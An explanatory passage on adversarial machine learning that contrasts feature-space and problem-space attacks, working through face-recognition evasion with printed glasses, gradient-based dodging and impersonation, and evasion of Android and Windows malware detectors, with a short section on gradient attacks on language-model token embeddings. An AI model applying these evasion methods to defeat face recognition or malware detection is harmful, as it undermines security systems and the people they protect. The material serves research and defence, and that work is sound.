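# Feature-space and problem-space adversarial attacks: from altered numbers to physical objects that defeat face recognition

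## How a face recognition system works and how it is attacked

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine learning model's input to make the model give a wrong answer. Face recognition researchers distinguish between digital and physical attacks. In a digital attack, the attacker shifts the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice and submits the altered file. In a physical attack, the attacker changes what is in front of the camera, for example by wearing glasses with a pattern printed on the frames. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) tested both, and its glasses became the standard early example of a physical attack. The distinction corresponds to a more general one between changes in feature space (the numbers a model takes as input) and changes in problem space (the things those numbers describe, such as faces,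 road signs or computer programs).

Feature-space and problem-space attacks differ largely in how many steps lie between the attacker's change and the system's decision, so this section follows one face through the whole process.

### From a face to a decision

Light reflects off the face, passes through a lens and lands on a sensor. Each cell of a typical sensor records only one colour, so the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring cells (demosaicing). It then corrects for the tint of the lighting (white balance) and compresses the result into a JPEG or a video stream. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) lists these steps, along with lens distortion and sensor noise, as changes that a pattern worn on the face must survive before it reaches a recogniser. The camera's output is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255.

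Next, a face detector, usually a separate neural network, puts a box around each face. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) names MTCNN and RetinaFace as leading examples. If the detector misses a face, the system can't recognize it. *CipherFace* (2025), a paper on recognition over encrypted data, cites an estimate that detection contributes up to 42% of a system's overall performance and alignment, the next step, another 6%. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports that commercial systems also check for printed photos, replayed videos and masks.

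Alignment turns, scales and shifts the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in roughly the same places in every picture. For *ArcFace*, a widely used training method, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) align each face using five facial points and crop the picture to 112 by 112 pixels. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an earlier network, from 98.87% to 99.63%. Wang and colleagues think that a network trained on enough people may no longer need alignment.

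The recognition network takes the crop, which is 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 numbers, and outputs a much shorter list called the embedding, which has 512 numbers for ArcFace. Training moves the embeddings of one person's photographs closer together and those of different people further apart, and ArcFace adds an extra gap, measured as an angle, between each person and the rest. Deng and colleagues also scale every embedding to the same length, which puts them all on a sphere, so two embeddings can differ only in direction.

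The last step compares the new embedding *a* with a stored one, *b*, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

This cosine similarity, *S*, is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If *S* passes a threshold, the system reports a match.

There is no standard threshold. The surveillance system in *City Sentinel* (2026) uses 0.35, and the system in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which searches crowds for missing people, uses 0.72. Both run ArcFace networks, so a score of 0.5 would count as a match in the first but not the second. A similarity score is not a probability of a match, and a threshold is meaningful only for one developer's algorithm, often only for one version of it, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides from NIST, the US standards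 agency that tests these algorithms. Operators usually set the threshold based on how many false matches they can accept. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. It also makes it easier for an attacker to go unrecognised and harder for an attacker to pass as somebody else.

An attacker who can edit the image file doesn't have to contend with lighting, the lens, sensor noise or the camera's processing. Some experiments also skip later steps. *ReFace* (2022), a paper on fast digital attacks, leaves out face detection and cropping for simplicity, so the altered pixels go straight into the embedding network. This setup favors the attacker more than uploading a doctored photo to a website would, because the site's software will still find, crop and resize the face.

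The person wearing the glasses has to get the pattern through every stage of the system, including the camera. When Sharif and colleagues allowed changes anywhere on the face, the digital attack needed to move each pixel by only 1.7 on average (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255). When they printed a pattern and scanned it back in, the average error per pixel was 22.9, more than thirteen times the change the attack needed. Attacks that use light instead of a worn object also have to go through the camera. In *Ghost Attack* (2026), the attacker uses a half-transparent reflector to lay the image of another person's face over their own, and the camera has to capture that reflection.

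### Known names and strangers

"Recognition" covers two tasks. The simpler one is choosing from a fixed list of people. The network has one output for each person it learned during training, which gives the probability that a photo shows that person. Sharif and colleagues attacked three such networks, with lists of 10, 143 and 2,622 people. A system of this kind identifies a stranger as somebody on the list unless the operator requires the top probability to exceed a minimum.

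Most deployed systems have to handle people who were never in the training data, which they do by comparing embeddings. Deng and colleagues train with a list of names, then discard the layer that outputs them. They also remove from the training set anyone who appears in the test set. Enrolling a new person then takes one photo and one stored vector, with no retraining. The stored vectors form the *gallery*, and the photo to be recognised is the *probe*. Verification compares the probe with one gallery entry ("is this the owner of the passport?"), while identification compares it with all of them. *Deep Face Recognition* (2018), a survey, separates closed-set identification, where the person in the probe is certainly in the gallery, from open-set identification, where they may not be and the system must be able to answer "not recognised". NIST notes that identification is also harder than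 verification, because the algorithm has to give a stranger a low score against every entry.

An attack on a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of people succeeds when it scores the wrong person highest, whereas an attack on an embedding system must push a similarity score across a threshold. A high success rate against a ten-person classifier is therefore rather weak evidence that the attack would work against a border-control search, even with the same glasses and the same wearer.

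### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. Kilany and Mahfouz, like many others, write as if the modification must also be imperceptible. That requirement suits an edited file but not the glasses, which anyone can see but which don't attract attention because wearing glasses is ordinary.

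An *evasion* attack manipulates the inputs to a trained model. In *poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself before anyone uses it. Sharif and colleagues rule out poisoning because they assume the attacker arrives after training and controls her own appearance. Everything below concerns evasion.

A *white-box* attacker knows the model fully, including its architecture and parameters. A *black-box* attacker has little or no knowledge of the model and at most can submit photos and see the results. NIST places a range of grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Few real attackers are likely to have white-box access to a commercial product. Researchers still study white-box attacks because they show how a system holds up against the worst-case attacker, and because they often *transfer*, meaning that an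 adversarial example built on a stand-in model also works on the real one.

An attacker may aim for *dodging*, which means not being recognised as oneself, or *impersonation*, which means being recognised as a particular other person. Some authors call dodging "obfuscation" or an "untargeted attack", and impersonation a "targeted attack". Dodging also has legitimate uses. *AuraMask* (2026), for example, describes filters that people can apply to their own photos so that a recogniser cannot link the altered picture to an unaltered one.

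### How a gradient finds the pixels to change

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a system has a match threshold of 0.40 on cosine similarity. An enrolled woman submits a new photo, it scores 0.71 against her stored embedding, and the system accepts her. An attacker then alters the file. The photo looks the same to any human, but it now scores 0.28, so the system no longer recognises her.

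An attacker can find such an alteration by treating the score as a function of the 37,632 pixel values in the crop. The gradient of this function is a list of how far, and in which direction, the score would move if each value were raised by one on its own. The software that trains neural networks already includes a procedure, back-propagation, that works backwards from the output and computes the whole list at once, without testing each pixel separately.

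The individual entries are tiny. Suppose their average size is 0.0000038. Changing one pixel value by 3 then does nothing anyone could measure. But if the attacker changes all of them by 3, each in whichever direction lowers the score, the effects add up to about 37,632 × 3 × 0.0000038 ≈ 0.43, which is the fall from 0.71 to 0.28. In general, for a change δ to an image *x* with gradient *g*,

$$S(x+\delta) \approx S(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

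and if no pixel value may move by more than ε, the lowest value the right-hand side can reach is $S(x) - \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. A model with this many inputs gives the attacker a great many small levers, all of which can push the same way.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same as the image changes, which is true only close to the starting point. The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, still takes only a single step. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one; Sharif and colleagues allowed up to 300. *Projected gradient descent*, the attack usually used to test defences, also moves the image back within the permitted limit after any step that takes it outside.

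That limit is the perturbation budget, and attackers and defenders normally state it as a bound on a *norm*, a measure of the size of a change. The three common norms are L∞, L2 and L0. If an attack adds 3, 0 and −4 to three pixel values, the change has an L∞ norm of 4 (the largest single change, ignoring sign), an L2 norm of 5 (the square root of 9 + 16) and an L0 norm of 2 (the number of values that changed). The worked example used an L∞ bound of 3.

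The glasses do not fit inside a budget like that. In Sharif and colleagues' set-up the frames covered about 6.5% of the aligned image, and within that area the colours could be anything a printer can produce, so the L0 norm is small and the L∞ norm can be enormous. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the two cases as different equations. An edit to the whole file is $x^{adv} = x + \delta$. A worn object is

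$$x^{adv} = (1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot p$$

where *M* is a mask, 1 where the object covers the face and 0 elsewhere, and *p* is the pattern on it. The object replaces pixels outright. The gradient still shows which way to push the colours of *p*, but it has far fewer pixels to work with, and each of them has to do more.

### Why impersonation asks for more

In the invented example, the woman had to lower her score from 0.71 to below 0.40 to dodge recognition. Now suppose she wants to pass as a particular colleague, whose stored embedding scores 0.05 against hers. She has to raise that score above 0.40. The two changes are about the same size, 0.31 and 0.35, so size alone does not explain why impersonation is harder.

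Dodging is easier than impersonating the colleague because many more embeddings achieve it. On a sphere in 512 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically within about 0.04 of zero (the standard deviation is 1/√512). A score of 0.40 is nine standard deviations from zero, so nearly the whole sphere counts as a successful dodge and only a tiny cap counts as the colleague. Real embeddings are not spread evenly over the sphere, but the difference in size between the two regions is so large that this hardly matters.

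Experiments mostly support the view that dodging is easier than impersonation. Sharif and colleagues expected dodging to need smaller changes, and when they drew their glasses onto digital photos, every set of attempts succeeded 100% of the time except impersonation against the system that recognized the most people. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports a wider gap. Adversarial patches for hiding a person cut mean average precision, a measure of how well a search ranks the right person's photos, from 90% to 0.4%, while patches for impersonating a chosen target succeeded 27% of the time on a set of celebrity faces. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.

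When a system picks one name from a fixed list, an attacker who impersonates someone else also dodges recognition as themselves, because only one name can score highest. Impersonation doesn't guarantee dodging in a system that compares embeddings, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*. Each stored person has their own threshold, and one photo can pass the thresholds for both the attacker and the person impersonated. In the example, an embedding exactly halfway between the woman and her colleague would score about 0.72 with each of them, and the system would accept it as either.

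Zhou and colleagues write the two goals as separate quantities for the attacker to minimise. With *e*(*x*) for the embedding of image *x*, scaled to length 1, they are

$$L_{imp} = \|e(x^{adv}) - e(x^{victim})\|^2, \qquad L_{dodge} = -\|e(x^{adv}) - e(x^{attacker})\|^2$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2*S*, so optimizing the first quantity raises the score with the victim and optimizing the second lowers the score with the attacker. An attacker with white-box access can monitor both scores and keep altering the photo until it crosses both boundaries. An attacker who works on a stand-in model tends to end up with a photo just inside the victim's boundary, and the real model's boundaries are in slightly different places. In black-box tests, Zhou and colleagues found that most of the photos that impersonated the victim still matched the attacker. Adding the two quantities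 did not work well either, because progress on one tended to undo progress on the other.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone only has to be matched to its owner, but someone on a watchlist who impersonates an employee to get through a door has to be matched to the employee and also avoid being matched to their own name.

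## What feature space and problem space mean

A person on a watchlist may know which pixel values would get them past a camera but own nothing that makes the camera produce those values. Malware authors have the same difficulty. It is fairly easy to find a list of numbers that a malware detector would accept (a feature-space attack), but harder to write a working program that those numbers describe (a problem-space attack). *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) proposed definitions that cover both situations and proved when one kind of attack implies the other. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) credits it with the first general mathematical account, and recent malware papers such as *Tarallo* (2025) still build on it.

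### Changing the numbers

The problem space, Z, is the set of real objects, such as programs, PDF files or sound recordings. In the watchlist case, the objects are people standing in front of a camera. The feature space, X, contains vectors of *n* numbers. A function φ, the feature mapping, takes an object *z* and returns its vector *x*, so φ(*z*) = *x*. For an Android app, φ might return 1 for each listed permission or web address that occurs in the app and 0 for the rest. For a face, φ includes every step from the lens to the crop.

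A classifier gives every possible answer *i* a score, $h_i(x)$, and returns the answer with the highest one. An attacker who wants the answer *t* tries to make this quantity small:

$$f_t(x) = \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x) - h_t(x)$$

Suppose a face recognition system with three possible identities scores a photo of Ana at 2.1 for Ana, 1.4 for Ben and 0.3 for Carla. With Ben as the target, *f* is 2.1 − 1.4 = 0.7. Once *f* drops below zero, Ben has the highest score and the attack has worked. An attacker who wants a safety margin κ continues until *f* is below −κ. In a system that compares embeddings, the match threshold minus the similarity to Ben can serve as *f*.

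The feature-space attack is then a search for the best change δ to the vector:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ f_t(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to } \delta \models \Omega$$

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and Ω is the set of constraints on the change. For images, Ω usually contains a perturbation budget. For software, Ω often allows the attacker to add a feature but not to remove one, because the malware may need the code that produces it.

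Some of these constraints are facts about the world and others are researchers' conventions. A pixel value can't exceed 255, but the rule that an attacker may change each pixel by at most 3 is a convention. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls it implausible that malware authors would keep their changes small in the defender's feature space, since they care about those features only when it helps them. A small limit on every pixel is too strict to allow the colours of a pair of glasses. It is also too loose, because it allows a faint pattern across the whole picture, including the background, which no glasses could produce.

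### Changing the object

In a problem-space attack, the attacker edits *z* itself. A transformation turns one object into another, and attackers usually chain several into a sequence **T**. The search becomes

$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{T} \in \mathcal{T}}\ f_t(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))) \quad \text{subject to } \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma$$

The attacker still wants a low *f*, but now alters lines of code or the colours on a frame, and the vector changes only as a result. Γ is the set of constraints on the finished object. Pierazzi and colleagues sort these constraints into four types and want researchers to state all four when they design an attack.

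*Available transformations* are the edits the attacker can make. An attacker modifying a program might add, remove or rewrite code. Pierazzi and colleagues only add code in their Android attack, to avoid damaging the malicious part. An attacker using glasses chooses colours within the outline of the frame. A printer must be able to reproduce those colours, and the pattern must still work when the wearer's head turns.

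The altered object must also still do what it did before, a requirement called *preserved semantics*. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so researchers rely on tests, or on edits that are safe by construction. In the talk *Trustworthy AI… for Systems Security*, Cavallaro (2023), who co-wrote the 2019 paper, suggests checking whether the altered malware crashes, still contacts its control server and still encrypts the victim's files. For glasses, the equivalent test is whether other people can still recognise the wearer, which a full face mask would fail.

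*Plausibility* concerns how the result looks to a person who inspects it. A program can work perfectly and still look as if a machine has mangled it. For the glasses, Sharif and colleagues favoured smooth colour transitions so that the frames would look like an ordinary, though garish, pair. Plausibility is hard to test automatically, so researchers often ask people instead. The standard also varies with the object. Quiring (2021) points out in *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* that malware contains suspicious code anyway, so a plausible edit may be one that raises no further suspicion.

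The last type, *robustness to preprocessing*, covers steps other than machine learning that could spoil the attack. An analysis tool may strip out code that never runs or permissions the app never uses. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack because it only added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. For glasses, the steps include compression and resizing. Pierazzi and colleagues also include lighting and distance from the camera here, and class Sharif and colleagues' attack as not robust to either.

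Formally, they require **A**(**T**(*z*)) = **T**(*z*) for every expected preprocessing step **A**, which means that the step leaves the altered object unchanged. This makes sense for a program when the preprocessing step is a tool that removes dead code. It is too strict for a photograph, because JPEG compression changes nearly every picture a little. The attacker only needs the compressed photograph to produce the wrong answer too.

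The problem-space constraints Γ determine the feature-space constraints Ω, because limits on real objects imply limits on their vectors. But some constraints in Γ have no counterpart in Ω. For example, an attacker may want an altered app to be about as large as a normal one. If file size is not among the features, no constraint on the vector can express that.

### From "preprocessing" to "artifacts"

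Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, keep three of the names and replace "robustness to preprocessing" with "absent artifacts". The 2019 paper had already used "artifacts" for traces in an altered app that simple checks can find without machine learning. The new name suggests a shift of emphasis from what a cleaning step does to the object to what the attacker leaves in it.

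For programs the two ideas mostly agree, since junk code that a tool could strip out is also junk code that a tool could report. "Absent artifacts" is the more natural description when the defender rejects a suspicious app outright and doesn't try to clean it. For glasses, the older name seems better. Motion blur isn't something the attacker left on the frames; it happens to the pattern on its way into the computer. (Quiring's thesis uses "artifacts" for something else again, namely shortcuts in a dataset, such as the code templates that programmers reuse throughout a competition and that give away who they are.)

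Quiring recommends robustness to preprocessing but does not require it. The same applies to a fifth constraint that Quiring adds, which is that the attack should not depend on a *semantic gap*, a mismatch between what the feature extractor reads and what the real application uses. In a PDF file, for instance, an attacker can insert bytes between two parts of the file that the feature extractor reads but a PDF reader ignores. This makes the attack much easier, because the attacker can write almost anything there without affecting the document. It also makes the attack fragile, because a defender can close the gap.

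### Getting from a vector back to an object

An attacker who has found an adversarial vector *x*′ needs an object *z*′ with φ(*z*′) = *x*′. Pierazzi and colleagues call finding such an object the inverse feature-mapping problem.

A feature vector may correspond to no object. Quiring gives the example of a feature that measures the depth of a function call in the tree that represents a program's structure. In C++ a call has to be inside a function, so the depth can never be 1, and no program has a vector with a 1 in that position. A vector may also correspond to many objects. If φ ignores comments, all programs that differ only in their comments share a vector. φ is not surjective in the first example and not injective in the second.

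How much trouble this causes depends on φ, and an invertible φ causes the least. φ is nearly invertible when the attacker uploads a picture that already has the size and format the network expects, because each pixel value is then one entry of the vector. The attacker can write the desired values directly into the file, except that they must be rounded to whole numbers, so 131.4 becomes 131.

Now suppose the website halves the width of the picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, so that $x = (z_1 + z_2)/2$. Pixel values of 100 and 120 give 110, but so do 90 and 130, and nobody can recover the original pair from the average. This φ is differentiable but not invertible, and for an attacker that is nearly as good. Raising $z_1$ by 1 raises *x* by a half, so by the chain rule

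$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_1} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{1}{2}$$

and the attacker knows which way to push each original pixel without ever inverting anything. With many pixels and features, the same rule reads $\nabla_z f = J_\varphi(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_x f$, where the matrix $J_\varphi$ lists how strongly each feature responds to each part of the object. An attacker who has a differentiable model of a printer and a camera can push the gradient back through those too, although the result is only as good as the model.

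For software, φ is usually neither invertible nor differentiable. An app either requests a permission or doesn't, and most small edits to its code change no feature, while a single added line can change several. The attacker also can't simply edit the app feature by feature to match the wanted vector. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who changes a feature from 1 to 0 by deleting a sensor from a malicious Android app. This produces the wanted feature value, but the app may no longer work.

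Attackers in this position have to search, and they can start in either the problem space or the feature space. Pierazzi and colleagues call a search *problem-driven* if it begins with random edits to the object and uses the classifier's outputs to learn which ones help. Quiring attacked systems that identify programmers by their coding style this way, using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones. A *gradient-driven* search uses the gradient to decide which features to change and an approximate inverse of φ to find edits that roughly produce those changes, as in *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025). *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) doesn't need to translate a feature vector back into a program, because its reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error, chooses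 only among edits that are feasible in a real program.

### Side-effect features

Even an attacker who knows how to add a wanted feature may get others along with it. Take an invented detector with five features, each 1 if the program has it and 0 if not:

$$\text{score} = 1.0\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2 - 1.2\,x_3 - 0.9\,x_4 + 0.7\,x_5$$

A simple detector could score a program with a weighted sum of five yes-or-no features and flag it if the score is positive. The features are whether the program sends text messages ($x_1$), contacts a suspicious web address ($x_2$), has a settings screen ($x_3$), shows a map ($x_4$) and requests the user's location ($x_5$). The Android detector that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked also uses a weighted sum of yes-or-no features, but it has 10,000.

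| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | caught |
| Altered vector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | evades |
| Real altered program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | caught |

In feature space, the attacker sets $x_3$ and $x_4$ to 1 and evades detection. But the only map code the attacker can find also requests the user's location, so adding it sets $x_5$ to 1 as well. The map lowers the score by 0.9 and the location request raises it by 0.7, for a net reduction of only 0.2. If the attacker had map code that didn't request the location, the score would fall to −0.3.

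The change to $x_5$ is a *side-effect feature*. Pierazzi and colleagues write η for the vector of all such changes, so the real program has the features

$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

with δ* = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) and η = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) here. They picture η as a projection: the attacker first jumps to the best point that Ω allows, finds that no real object lives there, and has to move to a point that Γ allows.

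Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attacker. If the detector's weight on $x_5$ were −0.7, the location request would have taken the score from −0.3 to −1.0. But an attacker who has already found the best vector within Ω can't gain from side effects, because no real object that respects Ω can score lower. In the table, −0.3 is the lowest score available to an attacker who can only add features, so any side effect from there either raises the score or leaves it unchanged.

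Pierazzi and colleagues count a change as a side effect only if the attacker makes it to satisfy Γ. Quiring uses the term more widely and finds several causes. One is the need to keep the object valid. For example, an attacker who renames a function has to rename it everywhere the program calls it. Another is overlap between features. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) discusses a detector whose features are single Windows system calls and runs of two and three calls in a row. Suppose a program makes the calls *open, read, send*, and the attacker inserts *wait* after *open*. Seven features change, because the insertion adds a new single call, replaces the pair *open–read* with *open–wait* and *wait–read*, and replaces the triple *open–read–send* with *open–wait–read* and *wait–read–send*.

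Rescaling has a similar effect. If φ divides each count by the total, then adding ten harmless calls to a program with ten calls halves the share of every call that was already there. The same edit can also have different effects in different parts of a program, since rewriting one loop changes different features than rewriting another. These effects make η hard to compute before the attacker has built the object.

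### What "feature space" refers to in image research

In the five-feature example, the features are clearly distinct from the program. With images, "features" can mean the vector that the model receives, the raw pixels of a picture file, or the numbers inside the network.

The model's input differs from the raw pixels because software usually crops and shrinks the picture first. A 12-megapixel phone photo contains 36 million numbers, while the ArcFace network takes in 37,632. Quiring writes ρ for the preprocessing and φ for the feature mapping proper, so the full mapping is φ(ρ(*z*)). Separating the two is useful because attackers can target ρ directly. In an image-scaling attack, which Quiring studies at length, the attacker prepares a large picture that turns into a different one when the software shrinks it, and this works regardless of which model comes afterwards.

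A network's *hidden activations* are the numbers its intermediate layers output, and Pierazzi and colleagues explicitly allow them as features. When they apply their definitions to image classification, the pixels are the problem space and the hidden activations make up the feature space. They therefore class φ for images as differentiable but not invertible, since many different pictures can produce the same activations. Ling and colleagues instead describe the usual gradient attacks on images as feature-space attacks that produce adversarial images directly. The same altered photo is therefore a problem-space object in one paper and the product of a feature-space attack in the other. Both descriptions are valid because the papers draw the line between φ and the classifier in different places.

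From here on, "feature space" means the set of vectors that a model can receive as input. For an image, the vector consists of its pixel values. The numbers inside the network, such as the face embedding, are called hidden activations.

### Altered vectors, simulated objects and real objects

Much of the research on physical attacks falls between choosing pixels freely and making a physical object, so describing it requires one more distinction.

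At one end, the attacker produces an *altered vector* and may change any entry within Ω. In a *simulated physical attack*, the attacker keeps to the limits of a physical object but draws it on a digital image, as in the previous section's formula for worn objects. At the other end, in a *physical attack*, someone wears the glasses in front of a camera.

Papers often describe the simulation as "physically realizable". The phrase is ambiguous, because Quiring mentions it as another name for problem-space attacks on physical objects, yet many experiments with that label never print the pattern. Researchers hope the pattern will work on a real object, but only a physical test can confirm that it does.

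The same three levels exist for programs. A researcher can flip entries in a feature vector, flip only the combinations that real code seems to produce, or build the program and run it. Pierazzi and colleagues use the middle level for planning. They first insert each piece of borrowed code into a nearly empty app to estimate its side effects, then build the altered malware and check it.

They list η = 0, meaning no side effects, for the glasses used against face recognition. This is reasonable for a drawing of the glasses, since the attacker searches directly over printable colours and the software pastes in exactly what the search found. It can't be right for the real frames if the features are the pixels that the camera delivers. Sharif and colleagues' print-and-scan test showed that printed colours differ from the intended ones. That difference separates the real feature vector from the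 wanted one, as the location request did in the malware example.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Uploading an edited photo to a website is a complete problem-space attack, even though nobody has printed or worn anything, because the object the website receives is a file and the attacker has that file. It is also very nearly a pure feature-space attack, because the attacker can set every pixel and φ is close to invertible. The remaining constraints in Γ are mostly that the site may shrink or recompress the picture and that a moderator may look at it. Not every digital attack is this close to a feature-space attack, since a malware author, for example, has far less freedom to set the features one by one.

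Drawing glasses on a photo is a real attack if the attacker uploads the edited file to a face-recognition website. If a researcher uses the same file as evidence about a camera at a door, the attack is only simulated, because the file leaves out the effects of the printer, the lighting and the wearer's movements.

Projecting a pattern onto a face is a physical attack in the problem space, even though it changes no object. The camera records a scene, and light is part of that scene, so switching on the projector transforms *z*. A projector can only add light, so with fixed camera settings the attacker can only raise pixel values. Many cameras also adjust their exposure automatically, and a bright patch may then have the unintended effect of darkening the rest of the picture.

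Holding up a photo of somebody else is a physical attack, but it is doubtful that it counts as an adversarial example. Under the formal definition, an attack succeeds when the classifier gives an object a label other than its true one. The system has therefore made a mistake if the true label is "the person standing at the gate", but not if it is "the face in the picture". The photo also fails two of the four constraints, at least when a guard is watching, because the guard can't recognise the person behind it and will probably wonder why they are holding it up. Face recognition researchers generally treat this as spoofing, or a presentation attack, and the checks for printed photos in commercial systems exist to stop it. An attacker may well prefer it anyway. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* similarly points out that knocking over a stop sign is a fully effective way to stop a model from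 seeing it and needs no optimisation. The half-transparent reflector in *Ghost Attack* falls somewhere between the held-up photo and the glasses, since the camera sees the attacker's own face and another person's at once.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. These vectors are also called embeddings, but they come at the start of the network, whereas a face embedding comes at the end. A researcher with full access to the model can skip the text and adjust the vectors directly by following the gradient. This is a feature-space attack with a severe inverse problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and vectors of 4,000 numbers, only 100,000 points in a 4,000-dimensional space correspond to tokens, and an adjusted vector will almost certainly not be one of them. The researcher can replace it with the vector of the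 nearest token, but that vector may be far enough away to undo the attack.

Pierazzi and colleagues class φ for text as differentiable, but this is true only from the vectors onward, because nobody can change a word by 0.01. The text attack they describe gets around this with a mixed search, in which the attacker uses gradients to find the words that most affect the model's output, then replaces them with words of similar meaning or swaps in characters that look alike. An attacker who can only type into a chat window has to work this way, but one who runs the model on their own computer can feed in the adjusted vectors directly, so the vectors are a real input for that attacker.

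## When an attack on the numbers can become an attack on the object

In the five-feature example, the attacker found a vector that evaded the malware detector but couldn't build a program with that vector. Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems relating the two kinds of attack. One gives a condition that every problem-space attack must meet, and the other a condition under which a feature-space attack guarantees that a problem-space attack exists.

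### No real attack without a feature-space attack

An attacker can turn an object *z* into one that the classifier labels *t* only if a feature-space attack exists, meaning that some change δ satisfies Ω and makes $f_t(x+\delta)$ negative.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose no allowed change to the vector works, but some sequence of real edits does. Each edit changes the vector a little, and together the changes add up to

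$$\delta^\dagger = \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_k$$

The finished object satisfies Γ. Since Γ determines Ω, any change that satisfies Γ also satisfies Ω. So δ† satisfies Ω and fools the classifier, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that Ω permits every change a real object could produce. If it does, a defender can rule out all real attacks by checking only vectors. This is easy for a detector that adds up weights, because an attacker who can only add features does best by adding every feature with a negative weight. In the five-feature example, a program that sends texts, contacts a suspicious address and already requests the user's location scores 2.5. Adding the settings screen and the map lowers the score to 0.4, which is still positive, so nobody can make that program evade the detector by adding code. Deep networks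 have no such shortcut, and a gradient search that finds no attack may have missed one.

The premise fails if a researcher chooses Ω for convenience. For example, a proof that a face recogniser withstands every change of at most 3 per pixel does not cover glasses, whose colours change pixels by more than that. Likewise, in malware research, Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues for changing at most 20 features, a limit that a malware author has no reason to respect. Even if a search within such a limit finds no attack, many may exist outside it.

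An Ω that is too large does less harm. The search may find attacks that nobody could carry out, but if it shows that Ω contains no attacks, no real attack exists either.

### When a feature-space attack is enough

The sufficient condition adds a demand on the attacker's abilities. For every allowed change to the vector, there must be a valid way to edit the object that produces exactly that change:

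$$\forall \delta \models \Omega \;\; \exists \mathbf{T}: \;\; \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma \;\text{ and }\; \varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta$$

If some allowed change fools the classifier, an attacker who can produce every allowed change can produce that one. To prove this, Pierazzi and colleagues assume that the attacker can edit the object to set any one feature to any value without changing the others. The attacker then makes these edits in turn for each feature that the successful change alters.

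Pierazzi and colleagues treat the existence of these single-feature edits as equivalent to the condition, but the two are not equivalent when features are linked. If map code always brings a location request with it, for example, Ω can permit the two features only as a pair. The attacker can then produce every allowed change, although no edit alters either feature alone. The theorem still holds in this case, but the step-by-step proof doesn't cover it.

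The condition is also stricter than an attack needs, since one evasive vector that the attacker can build is enough. Pierazzi and colleagues require every evasive vector to be buildable because an attacker may not know which edits lead to a particular one. They add a corollary that attackers who have clean edits for only some features can restrict the search to those features. In the five-feature example, the settings screen has no side effects. A program that sends texts but contacts no suspicious address scores 1.0, and the settings screen alone lowers this to −0.2, so the attack need not involve the map.

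The necessary condition requires Ω to allow every change a real object could produce, and the sufficient condition requires it to allow only those changes. To satisfy both, Ω must describe the attacker's abilities exactly, which is hard to do for a program and harder for a face in front of a camera.

Pierazzi and colleagues give images as a case where the attacker can change every pixel independently. That is true of an uploaded file, but someone wearing printed glasses controls only the pixels the frames cover, and can't set even those exactly. A successful attack on the whole digital photo therefore does not show whether any pair of glasses would work.

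### What a safety margin buys

Side effects can't improve on the best vector in Ω, so if an attacker starts from that vector, making the attack real can only reduce its confidence or leave it unchanged. Many attackers stop much earlier, as soon as *f* drops below zero, and side effects can then help or hurt the attack. If *f* is −0.05, a side effect that adds 0.2 raises it to 0.15 and the attack fails, while one that subtracts 0.2 lowers it to −0.25 and the attack succeeds with more confidence.

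The attacker usually can't tell in advance which will happen, so it makes sense to lower *f* further than necessary. An attacker who expects side effects to raise *f* by at most 0.2 should continue until *f* is below −0.2. This 0.2 is the margin κ from the definition of the attack. But a larger margin takes more edits, and each edit could break the object.

### Benign code inside malware

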